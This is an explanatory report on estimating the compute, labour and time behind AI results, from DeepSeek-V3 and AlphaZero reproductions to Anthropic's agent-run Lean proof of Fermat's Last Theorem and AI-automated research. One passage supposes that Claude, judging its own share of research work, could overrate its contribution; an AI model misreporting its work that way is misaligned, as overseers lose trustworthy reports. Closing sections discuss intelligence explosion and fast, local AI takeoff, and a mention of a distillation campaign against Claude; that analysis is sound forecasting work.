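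The OpenAI share depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, most of the $480 million total for final runs. The $5 billion for training and research compute is also partly a guess. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, plus $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. Assuming one year would raise the final-run share to 12%, and assuming three would lower it to 8%.

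Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail, researchers stop to fix errors and machines wait between runs. If Z.ai's final runs reached 30% utilisation and everything else reached 15%, final runs would account for 22% of FLOP instead of 12.3%, and the multiplier would fall from 8.1 to 4.6. A forecaster should therefore use the multipliers in the table for dollars or chip-hours, and a smaller one for FLOP.

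The multipliers are also averages over everything a company did in a year. Some of the spending went to basic research or to models that came out later or not at all, and no accounting rule assigns it to a particular release.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3, together with a technical report that gave the cost of training it:

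| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Later training on instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The GPU-hours are plausible. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 35% utilisation, based on the peak 16-bit speed that Denain and Wu use for the H800. With 2,048 GPUs, the main training would have lasted 54 days.

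DeepSeek stated in the same report that the total covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out the training of another DeepSeek model, from the R1 series, which supplied reasoning examples for the last stage. The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is not what DeepSeek paid for its machines.

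Many commentators nevertheless treated $5.6 million as the full price of catching up with American laboratories. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, NVIDIA's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any US company. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips than expected. The cost figure was only part of the reason for the fall, since it had been public for a month and DeepSeek's app had just become very popular.

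Applying the three multipliers gives a rough idea of what the figure omits:

| Multiplier taken from | Estimated R&D compute behind DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax (4.4) | $25 million |
| Z.ai (8.1) | $45 million |
| OpenAI (10.4) | $58 million |

This estimate excludes wages and assumes that DeepSeek divided its budget roughly as one of the other companies did, which nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm.

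A forecaster also has to compare the same kinds of costs. OpenAI's $5 billion for 2024 is almost 900 times DeepSeek's $5.6 million, but it covers a year of research on many models, while DeepSeek's figure covers a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 3 to 15 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. That saving is large, but much smaller than the 900-fold gap in dollars.

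### s1's 26 minutes

In early 2025, researchers mainly at Stanford University and the University of Washington reported training a reasoning model called s1 in 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. The run used about 7 GPU-hours and, according to news stories, cost under $50. The model solved 57% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 45% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

The team had started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which already solved 27% of the same problems. They trained it further on 1,000 questions with worked solutions, in which one of Google's Gemini models had written out its reasoning step by step. Training one model on another's output is called distillation.

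The inherited compute far exceeds that of the 26-minute run. Even at peak speed, 16 H100s could perform only 2.5 × 10^19 operations in that time. Alibaba trained the original Qwen model, which has 32.5 billion weights, on about 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. So the model that the team started from had taken at least 140,000 times as many operations as the 26-minute run. This excludes the compute behind the Gemini model, which Google has not published.

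The team's own experiments also took longer than the final run. The team had collected 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. To test whether the selection helped, they trained on all 59,000. This took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as much GPU time as the 26-minute final run, and gave no substantial improvement.

The 26-minute run still shows how little extra training can bring out step-by-step reasoning in a model that has already learned a great deal of mathematics. Anyone who can download such a model can repeat the work cheaply. But the run time doesn't measure how long a group would need to produce a reasoning model without Qwen and Gemini.

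### Tuning before AlphaZero's nine hours

DeepMind's game programs borrowed mostly from DeepMind's own work. A program that looks ahead needs many settings, such as how readily it explores unpromising moves and how long it searches. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing AI, calls finding the best values for all of them "a daunting task", because the settings' effects can interfere with one another.

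DeepMind's researchers first tuned AlphaGo one setting at a time. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes testing each value in 1,000 games against a fixed version of the program. Each value took 400 GPUs 6.7 hours to test, or about 2,700 GPU-hours. Testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days and 80,000 GPU-hours. It could also have missed the best combination, since the right value for one setting often depended on another.

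They turned to Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few tests:

1. Play 50 games with a new combination of settings and record the win rate.
2. Fit a statistical model to all the results so far. It predicts the win rate of every untested combination and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Test the combination with the largest expected improvement, E[max(f − f*, 0)], where f is its uncertain win rate and f* is usually the best result so far.
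4. Repeat, and finally choose the combination with the highest predicted win rate.

Playing 50 games measures the win rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 games. The statistical model can use these less precise results because it combines evidence from many tests, so each test needs only a twentieth of the computing. Finding a good combination of settings typically took up to a few hundred tests. If each game used as much computing as before, 200 tests would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, and the team tuned AlphaGo many times.

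Before the 2016 match with Lee Sedol, tuning raised the latest AlphaGo version's win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%, a gain of about 120 Elo points. The team also tuned the fast versions that generated AlphaGo's training games, and four of them gained between 129 and 300 Elo points. After each round of tuning, the team passed the new values to the colleagues developing the next version.

Tuning also changed the design. Early versions of AlphaGo judged a position both with a neural network and by quickly playing the game out to the end. Over successive rounds of tuning, the best mixture gave increasing weight to the network. According to Chen and colleagues, this eventually led the team to drop the playouts, and AlphaGo Zero never used them.

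Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's search settings also came from Bayesian optimisation, and that they reused them in AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go. They changed only the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, scaling it to the typical number of legal moves in each game. *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero*, a study of the simpler game Connect 4, found that choosing this noise setting well improved performance considerably.

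The nine hours of chess training exclude this work and AlphaZero's own trial runs. Silver and colleagues mention, for example, trying another way of representing chess and shogi moves, which gave almost the same result but trained slightly more slowly. They don't say how many such experiments they ran. Still, the same settings worked in three games, so a new board game probably needed little further tuning.

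### What other teams had to rediscover

Outside teams had to work out the details that DeepMind had not published. For ELF OpenGo, Tian and colleagues used shortened training runs to compare three values for the constant that balances exploring new moves against following good ones, and chose 1.5. They also had to choose a setting that keeps parallel searches from all examining the same moves, and settled on 1.0. Versions using 0.1 and 5.0 won only 22% and 30% of their games against the version using 1.0.

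The team could not even train the same prototype again, because it had changed the code during the original training. Tian's *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* lists "Reproduce our own progress!" as a later stage in the project timeline.

Minigo, an open-source reproduction that ran on Google's cloud computers, has a more detailed record of failed runs. The project's log, *Results*, begins with a two-week run on a small board in November 2017. The program improved quickly even though parts of its code were wrong. This made the later runs harder, because progress on the small board did not prove that the code worked. On the full-sized board, the developers found that they had mistimed their learning-rate cuts by a factor of ten. After they rewrote the software that handled training examples, a bug made the next run train on what was effectively noise.

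In July 2018 the team obtained about 600 TPUs and completed a full-length run of 700,000 steps in two weeks. The resulting program beat the professionals who tried it but lost to the best open-source programs. The team changed several settings and trained again, with similar results.

One especially important missing detail was the provisional value that a search gives to untried moves when it reaches a new position. Minigo's developers assumed that an untried move was about as good as the position it came from. They also tested a value of zero, which was how they read DeepMind's paper, but stopped after three days because training became unstable. During their fourteenth run, they learned from a forum for Leela Chess Zero, another reproduction, that AlphaGo Zero had treated untried moves as losses. They switched mid-run, and the program became much stronger.

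*Minigo* (2019) reports that ten days of training on 800 TPUs produced a program equal to ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, another open-source Go program. That is 192,000 TPU-hours, about as much as the July 2018 run. According to the log, the team did four more large TPU runs between July and its fifteenth run. If each took about as much TPU time, the successful run accounted for at most a sixth of the total. Counting the eight months of earlier runs on slower machines would lower that share further. This rough share falls within the range that Denain and Wu found for companies.

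In chess, volunteers lent their computers to Leela Chess Zero. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, recount that the project began in late 2017, beat its first grandmaster in April 2018 and won a cup against other leading chess programs in February 2019. This took far longer than AlphaZero's nine hours of training, mostly because the volunteers' hardware was slower and less plentiful, but the volunteers were also correcting and improving the program during that time.

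### OpenAI Five's ten months and its rerun

In OpenAI Five, the search for a good method took place inside the main run. During the ten months of training, OpenAI's researchers repeatedly changed the network and the rewards, added more of the game's characters and items, and adapted the system to new versions of Dota 2. To avoid starting again after each change, they developed a technique they called surgery, which transfers the trained weights into a modified network without changing how well it plays. They used it more than 20 times, and estimated that retraining from scratch after each major change would have made the project take 40 months.

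After the system beat the world champions, the team trained a new one, called Rerun, from random weights. It used the final version of the code and needed no surgery.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Training compute | about 770 petaflop/s-days (6.7 × 10^22 FLOP) | about 150 petaflop/s-days (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP) |
| Result | beat the world champions | won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

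Much of this fivefold saving came from knowing the right design and settings from the start, which the team had learned through the ten-month run. If that run counts as part of Rerun's development, the total compute is about six times that of Rerun alone, not counting any smaller experiments.

As with elapsed time, the larger compute figure is the better guide to a first attempt, even without counting the experiments around it. The smaller figure, 150 petaflop/s-days, was enough for a group that had OpenAI's finished code in 2019.

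### What a follower can skip

By the same reasoning, the final run alone may be the better measure of cost when forecasting how soon other groups will match a result, because followers who already know what works need not repeat the leader's search. Denain and Wu point out that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Followers learn from publications, rumours and the behaviour of released models. Knowing that something is possible also helps them decide where to concentrate their effort.

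Tanksley and Wunsch similarly conclude from the AlphaZero reproductions that reconstructing the system was difficult, but "not nearly as difficult as developing the contribution in the first place". They estimate that having DeepMind's code and trained weights would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude. A later project may even need less computing than the original's final run, as KataGo did when it overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth as much. However, Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes KataGo's own preparation for its 19-day run, which included an earlier one-week run and major bug fixes.

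Followers can also borrow a leader's work directly. Wu notes that Leela Zero at times trained on data from stronger ELF OpenGo networks, which probably made it learn faster. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in a distillation campaign. Such borrowing can make a follower's final run cheap, but only while the follower has access to the leader's model. Restricting that access could raise the cost again even if chip prices stayed the same.

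If followers skip most of the search, their final runs should make up a larger share of their R&D compute. The company data support this only weakly. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai was also behind the leading laboratories and its share is close to OpenAI's. Because the data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion. Z.ai may have been exploring its own ideas as well as running the experiments it needed to catch up.

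How much a follower can skip depends largely on what the leader has released:

| What the follower has | Compute to allow for |
|---|---|
| The trained weights | None for training; only enough to run the model |
| Working code, settings and data | About one final run |
| A paper with missing details | Several final runs (about six for Minigo) |
| Only the knowledge that it can be done | Up to the leader's full development compute, less whatever better methods save |

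The compute used in the final run is therefore a good estimate of what others need to reproduce a result when the recipe is public, and a minimum when it is not. There is no recipe to copy for a result that nobody has achieved yet, so a forecast based on final runs alone leaves out most of the compute needed.

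## Counting the researchers, and the AI agents that now share the work

Even a full account of development compute leaves out the people who chose the experiments and worked out why some of them failed. Their labour is the product of three quantities:

researcher-years = number of people × years on the project × share of their working time

Developers rarely publish how many people worked on a project, how long it lasted or what share of their time it took, so outsiders have to estimate all three. A paper's author list gives a first count of people. Announcement dates, journal records and the team's earlier papers show roughly how long the work lasted. The share of time is usually a guess, so it is best to try both a low and a high value.

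Author lists can overstate or understate the effort behind a project. They often include senior staff who gave it an hour or two a week, and leave out engineers who kept the computers running. Announcement dates can make a project look shorter than it was. DeepMind announced AlphaZero two months after AlphaGo Zero, but the journal *Nature* had received the AlphaGo Zero paper in April 2017, so the AlphaZero team may have had eight months rather than two.

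These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about how much earlier work to include.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have 20, 17 and 13 authors. These 50 names belong to only 28 people, because many appear on more than one paper. Work on AlphaGo began around 2014, about three and a half years before the AlphaZero paper.

| Work included | Assumptions | Researcher-years |
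|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero alone, low | 13 people, 2 months, a quarter of their time | 0.5 |
| AlphaZero alone, high | 13 people, 8 months, all of their time | 9 |
| All three programs | 28 people, 3.5 years, 20–50% of their time | 20–50 |
| Earlier research on Monte Carlo tree search | 250 papers at half a researcher-year each | 125 |
| Earlier research on deep networks | 2,000 papers at half a researcher-year each | 1,000 |

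The last two rows are only illustrations, since there is no agreed list of the papers that AlphaZero needed. Go programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. Research on the kind of network AlphaZero used goes back to the 1980s, and the shortcut connections that made it possible to train versions that deep date from 2015.

The right row depends on how much of the earlier work the next project would have to repeat. The first two rows roughly fit a team that already has AlphaGo Zero's code and wants to adapt it to another board game. The third row fits a group that knows about tree search and deep networks but must work out how to combine them for a new kind of problem. If the problem needs a new learning method, the last two rows at least give a sense of scale.

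Inherited work should stay in a separate row because many projects share it. Deep networks, for example, also made modern translation and image recognition possible. A forecaster who added all the labour behind deep networks to the total for each of these results would count the same labour several times.

Building on earlier work takes much less research effort. KataGo's paper has a single author, although the program also drew on its open-source predecessors. *Eric Jang* recounts how Jang built AutoGo with Claude's help during a few months' sabbatical. AutoGo therefore took well under one researcher-year, compared with 20 to 50 for DeepMind's three programs.

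### Staff as a share of development cost

Labour can also be estimated in money. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the development costs of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, including compute for both experiments and the final run. To estimate staff costs, they estimated how many people contributed and for how long, then valued that time at typical pay, including company shares.

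Research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total, and computing hardware for most of the rest. At those shares, a model with $100 million in hardware and energy costs would have staff costs of $41–96 million. That would pay for about 80 to 190 researcher-years at $500,000 each, or half as many at $1 million each.

Pay in shares makes this conversion especially uncertain, because a rise in a company's valuation can increase the apparent labour cost of a model even if staff work no extra hours. When this pay is excluded, staff costs fall to 19–33% of the total in Cottier and colleagues' estimates.

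The four models date from 2020 to 2023, and staff's share of the cost may have fallen since at the largest developers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. For staff to make up 29–49% of the combined cost, it would have had to spend another $2.0–4.8 billion on research staff. The upper end looks too high for a company that then had a few thousand employees, many of them outside research.

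### How much progress does a researcher-year buy?

Economists describe the link between research effort and results with a research production function. A common version is

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, such as algorithmic efficiency.
- R is research input, which may combine researchers and the compute for their experiments.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
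- λ measures how well extra effort adds up. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology improves.

If β is positive, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in many industries. Keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The paper also estimated that research effort across the US economy had to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

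When research input grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β, usually called r, is the return to research effort. In the long run, doubling research input multiplies A by 2^r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, so each doubling of research input made it about 1.7 times as efficient. Stockfish is a single program with a stable goal, so r could be quite different for language models.

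Whether r is above 1 matters because AI may eventually supply the research effort itself. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes θ × A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 (that is, if λ is larger than β) and slows down if r is below 1.

Estimates of r for AI depend heavily on what counts as input. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers grows by half. Dividing the logarithms gives r = ln 3 / ln 1.5, or 2.7. If experiment compute is also an input, with the same weight as labour, and grows 4.2-fold per year, combined input grows 2.5-fold per year and r falls to 1.2. Counting only the researchers would credit them with progress that the extra experiments helped to produce.

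### Can compute replace researchers?

The combined input R is often written as

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is research labour, K is research compute, and the equal weights are a simplification. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one can replace the other. Above 1, a laboratory that is short of compute can make up much of the loss with more labour. At 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers have nothing to do until more chips arrive.

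*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, that suggests the two are good substitutes.

The main estimate of the elasticity was 2.58. It fell to −0.10 under the assumption that an experiment is informative only if it is close in size to the leading models. Under that assumption, a laboratory's useful compute is the number of such experiments it can run, which grows much more slowly than its total compute because the leading models keep growing. This elasticity cannot be negative, so the second estimate amounts to zero.

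The table shows what happens to R when labour rises and compute stays the same. The two middle rows are for comparison.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

Whitfill and Wu's data cover only four companies and are too limited to show which assumption is right. The right assumption probably varies by task. For example, small experiments were enough to develop many of KataGo's improvements, though they probably understated the gains. Adding up researcher-years from well-equipped and poorly equipped laboratories is especially risky, since a year with plenty of chips may produce much more.

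### Christiano and Yudkowsky on EfficientZero

Research effort also affects how surprising a result should be. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from two hours of play. Christiano expected AI progress to be fairly gradual when many people work on a problem. Yudkowsky thought EfficientZero contradicted this view, if its reported result held up.

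Christiano replied that the size of a jump means little by itself. He wanted to know how fast the field had been improving, how many people had worked on earlier attempts and how directly they had aimed at the same measure, and how much effort the new project had put in. He guessed that the amount of play needed had fallen about fourfold in one year, twofold in the next, and then fourfold or somewhat more with EfficientZero. By those figures, the latest improvement was large but not unusual given the earlier ones.

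Christiano also argued that the field was small. DeepMind had not focused on learning from so little play when it built MuZero, its earlier program, and a much smaller academic group held the record in late 2020. That group's program was good at predicting what would happen in a game, while MuZero was good at searching ahead. Combining the two was an obvious step, but few academics had been willing to do the engineering work. Christiano said that if DeepMind had made a comparable effort after MuZero and failed, he would have given a similar new project only a 10–20% chance of big progress.

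Yudkowsky answered that the decisive advance in AI might come from a neglected area like this one. A method could receive little attention for two years because it was not yet profitable, then improve suddenly when a small team took it up. Richard Ngo, another participant, noted that DeepMind believed learning from less experience was important for general AI, yet had not worked harder on it. He took this as some evidence against the idea that important problems attract effort.

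Christiano accepted that his forecast depended on this idea. He expected any line of research leading to transformative AI to have more people working on it than language models had in 2021, because investors would see its potential early. He estimated that EfficientZero's field was more than a thousand times as neglected. A valuable AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would be a real challenge to his view.

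Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about EfficientZero than about whether important problems reliably attract effort. Counting researcher-years can help with Christiano's part of the argument, because a fourfold gain after five people have worked on a problem for a year is weak evidence that the same could happen where 5,000 people are already looking for improvements. It helps less with Yudkowsky's, because a forecaster would have to identify the important neglected field before anyone had invested in it. AlphaGo is compatible with both positions. Computer Go was a small field before DeepMind arrived, so a jump was more likely there, but few people outside the field expected one.

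### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The labour behind a result is harder to count when AI agents do much of the work. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example because the company published many details. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Claude's task was to rewrite a version of that proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

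Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run from the early hours of 7 August 2026 to the evening of 17 August, when the project's platform marked the theorem as proved. The team then spent another two days recompiling all the pieces and checking them as a single project.

A small team at Anthropic started the run, which involved dozens of agents. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional instructions about priorities. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. If Peng had worked on nothing else for the 11 days, Peng's time would come to 0.03 researcher-years.

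That figure leaves out the preparation. Anthropic reports that several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The effort succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others, so agents can see what to prove next. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, says Peng and three colleagues built the platform. If each of the four had spent six months on it, that would add two researcher-years, more than 60 times the steering time.

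The proof also used earlier human work directly. It builds on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and adapts 106 files from two other projects. One of those projects had already proved the theorem for a large class of exponents. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude's main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, and that this earlier project covers the smaller ones.

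Buzzard leads the other project, at Imperial College London, and has £1 million to run it for five years. That is far longer than 11 days, but the two jobs are different. Buzzard had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s, whereas Claude proved everything. But his project also has to add reusable definitions to Mathlib and produce a readable guide to the modern proof. Claude's version is unsuitable for Mathlib as it stands. About a fifth of its 13 million lines duplicate other parts of the proof, so the line count is a poor measure of the labour it replaced.

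Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his grant. The run produced about 6 billion output tokens. The Next Web multiplied this by the $50 per million that Anthropic charges for a comparable model, Claude Fable 5.1, and got $300,000. Anthropic's own cost per token is probably lower, but the calculation excludes the text that the agents read, the computers that checked the Lean code, and the wages of the people involved.

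Tokens can be roughly converted into operations by counting two operations per weight for each token. Anthropic has not published the model's size, but if it used 100 billion weights for each token, 6 billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^21 operations. With a trillion weights, they would take 1.2 × 10^22, about the same as AlphaZero's chess training. Reading text would add to either total.

### The same proof in 28.7 hours

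In November, Anthropic described a second run with 1,000 agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output tokens and one-seventh of the length. They did not use Prove2Me, and no researcher steered them.

This was a follower's run, much like OpenAI Five's Rerun. The agents received 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem, with a one-sentence sketch of the route. They also received 47 lemmas (intermediate results) proved in the first run. The staff had gone through trial and error too. When they tried teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk or processor capacity and had to stop or restart. They eventually gave each agent its own virtual machine.

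The two runs show why agent-hours cannot simply replace researcher-hours. If "dozens" means 50, the first run took about 13,200 agent-hours and produced 450,000 output tokens per agent-hour. The second took 28,700 agent-hours and produced 70,000 tokens per agent-hour. The second run used about twice as many agent-hours but a third as many tokens in total to prove the same theorem. Some of its agents may have spent much of their time waiting for others to finish.

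### The attack on HAWK in 60 hours

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released earlier that year, helped find a mathematical flaw in it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* that the model took 60 hours to find an attack that halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The discovery cost about $100,000.

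SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) states that the finished attack recovers a key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. This figure, which is easy to confuse with the 60 hours, is the time it takes to use the discovery against a small test version of HAWK.

The model did most of the research, while people gave it direction and verified the results. Their time is part of the effort behind a discovery, and verification matters more than usual here. Lean can check a proof of Fermat's theorem automatically, but someone has to make sure that a new attack works as described in the model's report. A working attack on the test version is strong evidence, since it either recovers the key or fails.

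Anyone using the $100,000 figure to forecast further discoveries also needs to know about unsuccessful searches. Suppose researchers had spent $100,000 on each of ten algorithms and found flaws in two. The average cost per discovery would be $500,000.

| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | HAWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 60 hours |
| AI work | Dozens of agents, 6 billion output tokens | 1,000 agents, about 2 billion output tokens | Claude Mythos Preview |
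| Compute cost | About $300,000 at list price | About $100,000 at the same price | About $100,000 |
| Human labour during the work | Occasional steering by one researcher | No steering | Direction and verification |
| Left out of these figures | Failed attempts, Prove2Me, earlier Lean projects | The first run, trial runs, building the set-up | Researchers' hours, any unsuccessful searches |

None of the three cost figures includes training the model. A company that already has the model can ignore that cost when planning another project, but a group without access to the model cannot.

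### When AI does part of the research

The same problem now affects estimates of the labour behind new AI models. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development its models perform. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

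The measure uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company arrived at the estimate as follows:

1. It drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents.
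2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. Anthropic used its own model as the judge, which is an obvious weakness because Claude could overrate its own contribution. Such overrating is less likely to explain the rise from under 1%, unless the judging changed between the two dates.

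If the tasks Claude leads had once taken 26% of staff time and now took none, the same staff could do 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much work. A 26% share therefore does not mean that 26% of the researcher-years have disappeared. The gain is smaller because supervision takes some time, and larger because Claude also helps with other tasks. Staff may also run many experiments they wouldn't have bothered with before, which would increase the amount of work more than it increases progress.

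Progress will usually speed up by less than labour does, because researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the speed of overall AI progress. It puts the figure at around eight times in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's own statement implies about 40 times, a figure Redwood Research considers much too high.

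If progress is proportional to labour speed raised to the power a, then a = ln 2 / ln s, where s is the speed-up needed to double progress. The table applies each value of a to a fourfold gain in staff productivity.

| Source of estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Exponent a | Progress from a fourfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5× | 0.43 | 1.8× |
| AI Futures Project | 8× | 0.33 | 1.6× |
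| Anthropic | 40× | 0.19 | 1.3× |

All three are compatible with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

The kind of work left to people also matters. In *Eric Jang*, the researcher says Claude was very good at tuning settings and running experiments, but poor at choosing the next experiment or recognising a dead end. Jang often had to spot faults in the software by asking the right question. A few hours of that judgement may have saved weeks of agents' work. Counting Jang's time and Claude's in the same unit would hide this difference.

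An estimate of how much human direction a project needs can become outdated within months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal test of whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

For recent results, it is safer to record human hours, agents' compute and the degree of human direction separately. Converting agents' work into "equivalent researcher-years" can help show its scale, but adding that figure to the compute total would count the work twice, because the total already includes it.

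Companies would need to publish much more for outsiders to do this well. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its figures from inside the company. Until other developers provide comparable data, a short author list on a paper could mean either that the method was easy to find or that AI agents did most of the searching.

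## What elapsed time can tell a forecaster

Elapsed time is usually easier to find than compute or labour, and some forecasters have treated it as important evidence in itself. In October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that how quickly the program had learned supported his side of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson began debating how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability", which he nicknamed FOOM. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and by "local" he meant that one AI system would pull far ahead of everything else by repeatedly improving itself. Hanson also thought AI could make the economy grow much faster, but he expected many companies to share the improvements.

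### Three days and two years

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. His post, available from MIRI as *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, refers to two periods of time.

One training run took three days, but the field took two years to go from programs that had never come close to beating a professional to programs that no professional could challenge. Much of the research that made the three-day run possible happened during those two years.

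Yudkowsky's main argument about speed rests on two years of progress in Go. He had expected AI to advance suddenly once it could improve itself. But human researchers produced a sudden advance in Go just by improving and simplifying the design, so he concluded that a sudden advance doesn't require self-improvement.

Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero's three days of training to answer the argument that AI would progress slowly because it lacked the knowledge people had built up over centuries. The program used no human knowledge of Go strategy, yet it became stronger than the AlphaGo versions that had learned from human games. In Yudkowsky's comparison, people had needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days.

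The comparison is fair as a measure of time, but AlphaGo Zero had far more practice than any person. A professional who plays five games a day for 15 years plays about 27,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million, about 180 times as many. It probably learned much less from each game than a person does.

The post also gives AlphaGo Zero's hardware as four TPUs, but those are the chips it played on. Training probably used about 1,600. That weakens the result as evidence for a local advance, because a small, isolated project could not easily have obtained so many chips. Yudkowsky did acknowledge that Google's TPUs might be one reason nobody else could build the program.

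Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Its first point is that AlphaZero passed all human knowledge of Go "after a day or so of self-play", which roughly fits the 34 hours AlphaZero trained on Go. Yudkowsky concluded that neither human ability nor human learning speed limits what AI can do, and warned that events may move too fast for people to react.

AlphaZero is good evidence that a program can pass human level without slowing down for lack of human examples. It doesn't support Yudkowsky's other claim, that a much smarter system could learn from less evidence than people need, because it played 21 million games to learn Go.

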